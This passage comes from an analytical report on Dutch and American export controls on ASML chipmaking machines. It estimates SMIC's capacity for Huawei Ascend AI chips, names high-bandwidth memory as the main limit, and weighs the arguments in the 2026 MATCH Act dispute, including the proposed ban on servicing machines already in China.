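| Performance per chip, in H100-equivalents | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| H100-equivalents per wafer | 12 | 21 |

One H100-equivalent is the peak arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. The value for the 950 comes from Epoch AI's specifications, and the value for the 910C comes from Epoch AI's production totals. The 950 is slower than the 910C, but a wafer of 950s provides about 70% more compute than a wafer of 910Cs. At these rates, 1,000 wafers a month would yield roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents a year, before any losses in packaging.

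Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. If a fifth of them failed in packaging, Huawei would need about 2,700 wafers a month, less than 5% of SMIC's advanced capacity as estimated by Patel and colleagues. The yield may be lower than assumed in the table. In an Epoch AI example, 70% of phone dies of 137 square millimetres work, which implies nearly twice the table's defect density and a yield of only 35% for the 950. Huawei would then need about 4,400 wafers a month, still under 8% of SMIC's advanced capacity. By the earlier guess about exposures, that would take about two scanners.

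SMIC has commercial reasons to keep the share of its wafers used for AI chips low. Patel and colleagues note that while yields are poor, small phone chips make better business sense than large AI dies. But SMIC could allocate several times as many wafers to AI chips as their production now requires.

### Estimates of what Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's Ascend chip output differ by a factor of four for 2025 and by more for 2026. The highest figure for 2026 comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which used deliberately generous assumptions to show that Huawei would trail Nvidia even under them. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report on Huawei's plans.

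| Source | Date | Ascends in 2025 | Ascends in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government, cited by the House Select Committee on the CCP | October 2025 | at most 200,000 | none given | official assessment |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | stocks of dies and memory; no smuggling in 2026 |
| IEEE ComSoc | 2025 | about 300,000 (910C only) | 600,000 (910C only) | people familiar with Huawei's plans |
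| Council on Foreign Relations | December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million | deliberately high assumption |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | memory supply, source by source |

The Council called its 800,000 double the highest public estimate, although Patel and colleagues had published a slightly higher one three months before.

The estimates for 2025 may differ partly because they count different things. The American figure is for chips that Huawei was "indigenously manufacturing", while Patel and colleagues include dies from TSMC. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million of those dies in violation of US export controls. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million worth of TSMC's 7 nm wafers through another company, Sophgo.

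Because of these dies, Ascend output is a poor measure of what the Dutch scanners in China produced. Patel and colleagues count about 1.3 million Ascends shipped in 2024 and 2025. A 910C uses two dies and the older 910B uses one, so those chips took roughly 2 to 2.2 million dies. On paper, TSMC could have supplied all of them. SMIC did make Ascend dies in those years, but many of the dies in the 805,000 chips of 2025 were made in Taiwan. The stock of TSMC dies was due to run out by mid-2026, so the Ascend 950 is a better test of what SMIC can produce.

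Epoch AI converts its estimate of 1.5 million chips for 2026 into 880,000 H100-equivalents, against 23 million for Nvidia. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's total, and at most 6% at the edges of Epoch's uncertainty range. The Council on Foreign Relations starts from a higher chip count and reaches a similar 4%, which falls to 2% in 2027. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an Institute for Progress estimate measured in B300s, a newer Nvidia chip. It puts Huawei at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, about 1–2% of the 6.89 million for the United States.

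Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI compute that China produces, which would put the national total near 1.1 million H100-equivalents, just under 5% of Nvidia's output. This percentage and the earlier ones don't measure China's share of world AI compute, because Chinese companies also run imported chips and Nvidia is not the only other producer. Comparisons based on peak speed also overstate Huawei's position, because its software is less mature. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei engineers.

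### Memory as the tighter limit

If SMIC needs only a small part of its capacity for Ascends, something else must be limiting production. Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues agree that it is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies mounted beside the processor. The short, dense connections let it deliver data far faster than ordinary memory. Without HBM, the processor sits idle much of the time because data arrives too slowly.

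The United States announced controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China between those dates, and that China's total stock of foreign HBM was 13 million stacks. Each Huawei 910C chip uses eight stacks, so the total was enough for about 1.6 million chips. They forecast that CXMT, China's main memory maker, could make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips.

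Their forecast for 2026 was much lower than Epoch AI's later one, but the two agree on the domestic part. Epoch AI thinks Chinese HBM will support about 240,000 Ascends. It gets to 1.5 million by adding 430,000 chips with memory stockpiled or smuggled earlier, 80,000 with newly smuggled HBM, and 750,000 of a version called the 950PR. (It describes its smuggling figures as highly speculative.)

The 950PR probably uses cheaper memory with less bandwidth. Huawei designed it for the stage in which an AI model reads a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little movement of data. To write the answer, the chip must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory, so slow memory is a greater handicap at that stage. Half of Huawei's expected output in 2026 therefore consists of chips it designed to work around the shortage. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory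 as unsuitable for leading models, and they failed to predict how many such chips Huawei would make.

China's negotiating position also suggests that memory was the constraint. Patel and colleagues report that China asked the United States to relax the HBM controls but did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. This may be partly because the Dutch government licenses most scanner exports. CXMT already processes about 250,000 wafers of ordinary memory a month, so it evidently has scanners. In September 2025 it lacked the tools to convert those lines to HBM, which requires vertical connections through each die and equipment to stack the dies.

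### How much of this is due to the Dutch order

Several controls hold back the Ascend. The lack of EUV keeps SMIC's best process at about half the transistor density of TSMC's N3P, the process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. American rules prevent Huawei from legally producing chips at TSMC and cut China off from foreign HBM. They also restrict sales of the NXT:1980i to advanced factories, as well as many of the etching, deposition and inspection tools those factories need. ASML told the Dutch broadcaster NOS (2025) that a chipmaker needs machines from several suppliers, not just a lithography machine. The Council on Foreign Relations is describing the combined effect of these controls when it attributes SMIC's position at 7 nm to "U.S. and allied equipment export controls".

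The 2023 order had a narrower effect. Once the licences ended, Chinese factories that wanted an NXT:2000i or a later model had to use an NXT:1980i instead. The order's effect is therefore the difference between the two machines, multiplied by the number of newer ones China would have bought. Suppose, purely for illustration, that better scanners would have cut SMIC's defect density from 0.14 to 0.10. The yield of an Ascend 950 die would rise from 57% to 67%, and each wafer would produce 17% more working dies. In 2026, most of those extra dies would have had no suitable memory, so Huawei would have shipped about the same number of chips, though SMIC would have saved some wafers and money.

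Estimating the order's effect properly requires a comparison with what China could have produced without the order but with every other control in place. Patel and colleagues made such a comparison for memory. They calculated that with enough HBM for every die, Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of 300,000. Doing the same for the Dutch order would require knowing how many newer scanners SMIC and the memory makers would have ordered from 2024 on, which factories they would have put them in, and SMIC's unpublished yields for the same chip on both kinds of machine. The rise in NXT:1980i orders suggests that buyers replaced at least some of the machines they lost access to.

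The order could matter more as memory becomes less scarce. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei's Chinese suppliers in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from 2.7 to 9 times. Huawei would then need more and better silicon for each stack of HBM, made with the finer SMIC processes that benefit most from a precise scanner. The AI Futures Project points out that until China can build suitable machines of its own, it can expand 7 nm production only with imports that the Dutch government controls. However, Dutch controls have covered the NXT:1980i only since the 2024 extension, not since Schreinemacher's original order.

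## The industry's objections and the 2026 dispute over a wider ban

ASML's executives have criticised export controls since before the Dutch order. They argue that the controls push China to build its own machines, that Washington's motives are commercial or ideological, and that ASML loses sales. The criticism grew sharper after members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026. The act would stop Chinese companies from buying any immersion DUV machine.

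ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, who took over from Peter Wennink in April 2024, thinks governments should protect the most advanced technology but not shut a whole country out of the supply chain, according to 驱动之家's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026). The 2023 order came close to that policy, since it covered only the more precise immersion machines.

### What ASML stands to lose

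China accounted for 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company expected about 20% in 2026, according to an MP's question to the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026). In October, ASML still expected 20%, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). Orders from AI chipmakers elsewhere also lower China's share, so the drop does not prove that controls have cut sales to China.

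Rochefort (2026) reported in October, in *Les ventes d’ASML en Chine bondissent de 109 %*, that ASML's sales in China had risen by 109% in a single quarter. Chinese customers may have been buying ahead of a possible ban, as they did before earlier controls. But the sale of a few expensive machines can change a quarter's figures a lot.

The bill puts up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). JPMorgan estimated that the bill could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, 葉 (2026) reported in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. That is only half of China's current share of ASML's revenue, presumably because ASML could still sell simpler machines in China and some of the immersion machines elsewhere.

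ASML therefore has a strong financial reason to argue that a ban would backfire. Its lost revenue is a cost to the Netherlands, but it is weak evidence of whether controls limit China's chips.

### Security or commercial advantage

In July 2024 Wennink said on Dutch radio that ideology was driving the dispute more than facts were (Fortune, 2024). Two months later Fouquet said that the American campaign had become more "economically motivated" (Sterling, 2024).

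The history of etching tools gives them some support. Multi-patterning needs precise etching as well as precise scanners, and American companies sell many of the etching tools. *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, from IEP@BU, a policy institute at Bocconi University in Milan, points out that these companies could still sell their best etching tools to China after Washington persuaded the Dutch to block EUV in 2019. It adds that the American measures of October 2022 left out etching until Dutch companies complained. The MP Laurens Dassen gave much the same account in written questions to Reinette Klever, Schreinemacher's successor. Klever neither confirmed nor denied it, citing diplomatic confidentiality (Dassen and Klever, 2024, *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)*).

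More recently, the complaints have come from American companies. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that they are not allowed to service tools in China's advanced factories, while ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron are. Servicing can provide up to 25% of a toolmaker's income. In the announcement by Senate Democrats, the bill's Senate sponsors say they want to end this difference.

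Commerce is therefore part of the case for the bill. It is a less convincing explanation for the ban on immersion machines, because no American company makes them and so none would gain the orders ASML lost. Washington's approval of large AI chip sales to China is a better reason to doubt that its policy is consistent. A control with a commercial motive can still reduce the number of chips China makes.

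### Whether controls speed up Chinese machines

Wennink warned in January 2023 that China would develop the machines itself if it could not buy them, according to Fortune's (2023) report on the talks between Washington, The Hague and Tokyo. Fouquet repeated the warning in May 2026, asking Reuters how long someone in a desert with no access to food would take to make a garden, as Global Times reported. In October ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese development of competing technology, according to Zhang.

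The argument's premise is that toolmakers need factories to run their machines in volume, find the faults and pay for the next version. Chinese factories have little reason to put up with an inferior local scanner while they can buy from ASML, but a ban would give local toolmakers the whole market.

Fouquet says in 驱动之家 that ASML has held close to 100% of the Chinese market for nearly 30 years. @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous lithography engineer, argues in an essay that continued sales of some immersion machines will keep Chinese start-ups out of the market indefinitely. The engineer cites the Japanese company Nikon as an example, saying it builds immersion scanners as good as ASML's but cannot get them into advanced factories.

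But China was trying to build its own machines long before 2023. @lithos_graphein traces the country's failed attempts back nearly two decades. The Dutch order can at most have sped up that effort, and probably not by much, since Chinese factories could still buy the NXT:1980i.

EUV is a better test, because China has had no legal access to those machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine after a six-year government effort. The prototype generated EUV light but had not produced working chips. The government was aiming for 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The effort began at about the time the Dutch blocked EUV exports, which fits ASML's argument, although China had wider reasons to want its own chip industry. The project also shows that developing a substitute takes years, even with state backing.

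Fouquet himself said in July 2024 that China was a decade behind and would struggle to recreate EUV, according to Fortune.

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that American officials had told ASML they were concerned China might already have one of its EUV machines. ASML denied it, according to 24matins' *La guerre des semi-conducteurs passe par ASML* (2026). 驱动之家 reported that the company had accounted for 314 machines in operation and 26 retired ones, none of them in mainland China. In July the Dutch trade minister told parliament that the authorities had no cause for enforcement action, but would not say whether Washington had shared any evidence (Sjoerdsma, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, 2026). The allegation remains unproven. One EUV machine would add little to China's output, though engineers could learn a lot by taking it apart.

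China is further along with immersion. Tom's Hardware has named Shanghai Aishengna as the maker of the country's first domestic immersion scanner. China still has a long way to go from a first machine to a reliable fleet, and the jump in ASML's sales suggests that Chinese chipmakers do not yet see local scanners as a replacement. @lithos_graphein rejects estimates that China will be able to make the restricted types by 2030.

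Controls can slow China's chipmaking now while speeding up the development of its own chipmaking tools. According to Sterling, Fouquet said in September 2024 that existing restrictions were already slowing Chinese advances in chips. A ban's effect on AI compute depends on how many machines it would keep out before Chinese ones could replace them.

Suppose that without a ban China would need ten years to make a suitable immersion scanner in volume, and that a ban would cut this to seven. (Both numbers are invented.) China imported about 45 immersion machines a year between 2021 and 2024, so at that rate a ban would deprive it of 450 machines over ten years. To replace them by the end of the tenth year, Chinese toolmakers would have to build 150 a year from the start of the eighth, more than three times the earlier import rate.

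On these assumptions, a ban would leave China with fewer machines for a decade or more, even though it would speed up China's shift to domestic machines. ASML's argument is stronger over a longer period. Once China can make enough good scanners, ASML loses its market there and the Dutch government loses its leverage.

### What the MATCH Act would change

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers all immersion machines "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". This would remove the distinction at the centre of the Dutch order.

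Supporters of a wider ban think the 2023 Dutch controls covered too few machines, because those left out can also make AI chips. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that without the most critical machines China "can't make their own chips" and probably would not be able to for years, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). TSMC made its first 7 nm chips with the NXT:1980i, which supports the criticism of the 2023 controls. This is weaker support for Mast's prediction, since China already has many immersion machines.

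Fouquet defends the sales by pointing out that the DUV tools ASML sells to China use technology from 2015, "eight generations" ago, Global Times reported. But a machine's age is a poor guide to what a factory can make with it.

The Dutch have required licences for the NXT:1980i since 2024, so the dispute is now mainly about how often the ministry should grant them. The MATCH Act would have American officials seek matching controls from allied countries that make key chipmaking equipment. FDD Action, a lobbying group that backs the bill, names the Netherlands and Japan as the main targets in *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). If a country did not comply in time, Washington would apply its own controls to that country's exports. The bill would give Washington authority over any foreign product that contains any American content or is made with American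 technology. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security applied the any-content rule only to a narrow band of scanners going to advanced factories. The bill exempts existing factories in China that foreign companies own.

The Senate version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), is similar but describes "positive incentives" as part of the best path to agreement. It also requires officials to certify that diplomacy has failed before they impose controls on an ally's exports. Michael Baumgartner, the House bill's sponsor, offered a softer text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), before the House committee advanced the bill on 22 April.

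| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House substitute, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to comply | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Export licences | policy of denial | policy of denial | presumption of denial |
| Servicing in advanced factories | licence needed, policy of denial | licence needed, policy of denial | licence needed |
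| Expiry | after five years | none | after five years |

ChinaTalk calls the House and Senate versions identical in substance, but the Senate bill has no expiry date, which is a substantial difference. The substitute differs more. It refers to an entry in the American control list with one condition removed, presumably the overlay limit, and no longer names immersion machines directly. Its main clauses require a licence for servicing but don't tell officials to refuse it. However, a later clause requires officials to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", apparently the presumption of denial that applies to exports. The Dutch minister read the proposal that way in May.

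Both bills as introduced also cover tools for making through-silicon vias, the vertical connections in high-bandwidth memory. Memory currently limits Huawei's AI chips more than processor dies do, so this clause could affect China's AI compute sooner than the ban on immersion machines. But according to ChinaTalk, Chinese etching and deposition tools are already at or near the level that advanced chips require. ASML's prediction that China would quickly replace restricted tools is therefore more plausible for etching and deposition tools than for ASML's immersion machines.

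Supporters hope to pass the MATCH Act as part of the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of that bill on 5 June (Ripon Advance, *Rounds cheers committee passage of 2027 NDAA*, 2026), and the House passed its own on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). By late November the MATCH Act was "riding on" the Senate's defence bill, according to @lithos_graphein.

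House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus for limits on chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His committee had received the MATCH Act in April. As of 5 December Congress had not passed the bill, and its backers wanted a final vote before the holiday recess, according to 葉.

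### The Dutch response

Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, told parliament on 12 May that the government shared its partners' security concerns but opposed the bill's reach into other countries. In his view, each country is responsible for its own export controls. He defended the same "surgical", country-neutral and case-by-case approach that Schreinemacher had set out in 2023. He also warned that broad measures like these could significantly reduce chip companies' revenue and weaken their market position.

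This conflicts with a bill that names China and makes refusal the default. But the conflict is partly one of form, because the bill would accept other policies with "the same practical effect". The Dutch government could keep its neutral rules and refuse almost every application to export to China. Washington would then in effect be deciding Dutch licence applications, which is what the government objects to.

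On 15 June Sjoerdsma gave a second set of answers, to MPs who asked how the Netherlands might protect its companies. Sjoerdsma (2026) said that European law offers several ways to soften the effect of other countries' extraterritorial rules, but he would not speculate about using them against the MATCH Act or predict how China might retaliate. He said that a Chinese decree allows countermeasures against foreign extraterritorial laws, including listing organisations that help carry out those laws. If ASML stopped servicing Chinese machines to avoid American penalties, it could therefore face penalties from China.

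The government's language became stronger as the defence bill advanced. Xinhua reported in *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions* (2026) that Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the MATCH Act harmed Dutch sovereignty and national interests. On 2 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the act "extremely imprudent" and said he would raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had said on 30 November that allies should agree on export controls through consultation. According to 葉, a senior European official said the White House had described the bill as an initiative of Congress alone.

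ChinaTalk argues that the alliance would survive the dispute. It compares the bill to Ronald Reagan's 1982 attempt to stop European companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline, which he abandoned within months after European governments ordered the companies to continue. It cites two differences: Washington has negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese for years, and a ban on chip tools threatens particular companies more than it threatens national security. The second point understates the Dutch complaint, which is also about who decides Dutch policy.

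### Servicing the machines already in China

Washington was pressing the Netherlands to stop servicing Chinese machines as early as April 2024, according to Fortune (2024). The Dutch already have some control over this work by requiring licences for parts, software and technology. But as Dassen and Klever show, the government does not treat a licence requirement as a ban.

The bill defines servicing broadly to include repairs, calibration, training, software updates and remote advice. ChinaTalk explains that toolmakers keep full-time staff at the factories because the machines need constant attention. Some experts think all the tools would stop working within a year without servicing.

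ChinaTalk itself doubts this. Most of the field engineers whom ASML and Tokyo Electron employ in China are Chinese and would stay if their employers left. The factories could hire them directly, probably at higher salaries.

Parts would be harder to replace than people. The lasers that light a scanner wear out, and they come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or the Japanese company Gigaphoton. ChinaTalk finds the bill vague on whether these companies could still deliver them, but the text is fairly clear. It covers components, and the House substitute lists deep-ultraviolet light sources among its examples. Enforcement is less certain. Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply replacements, and unauthorised dealers already sell parts for many tools.

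Chinese factories could also build up stocks, since even the shortest deadline gives them five months' warning. Both bills mention the risk that China will stockpile equipment during any extension. How long the scanners would run after that depends on how many lasers, lenses and other parts the factories hold, which outsiders do not know.

@lithos_graphein fears that a service ban would drive ASML out of Chinese factories, leaving Chinese engineers free to take the scanners apart and collect the data they generate. According to the essay, ASML uses this data to improve its machines, and even the factories running them cannot see it. @lithos_graphein argues that Shanghai Aishengna could use the data to learn to build the machines that export controls now deny to China.

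Readers cannot check the author's experience or employer, so the argument has to be judged on its merits, and part of it is convincing. A factory that depends on ASML has a strong reason not to let a competitor dismantle its scanners, and a service ban would remove that reason. But China already owns the machines and could sacrifice a few for study today. The argument also depends on Chinese engineers getting access to the hidden data and then using it to build a complex machine that requires many specialised suppliers.

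ChinaTalk is more convincing on the near term because it separates the skills China has from the parts it lacks. It concludes that the bill would make a substantial difference but would not stop Chinese chipmaking. @lithos_graphein identifies a long-term drawback that ChinaTalk largely overlooks. But the worst outcomes that supporters and critics describe are unlikely to occur together, because idle scanners would produce no new data. If local engineers kept most of the machines running, China would lose less production and learn more.

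A service ban would also have to idle a very large share of the scanner fleet to limit AI chips, because Huawei's AI processors occupy so little of it. Memory makers need scanners as well, but factories could keep the AI lines running with parts from machines that print older kinds of chip. Production of phone and car chips would probably suffer first.
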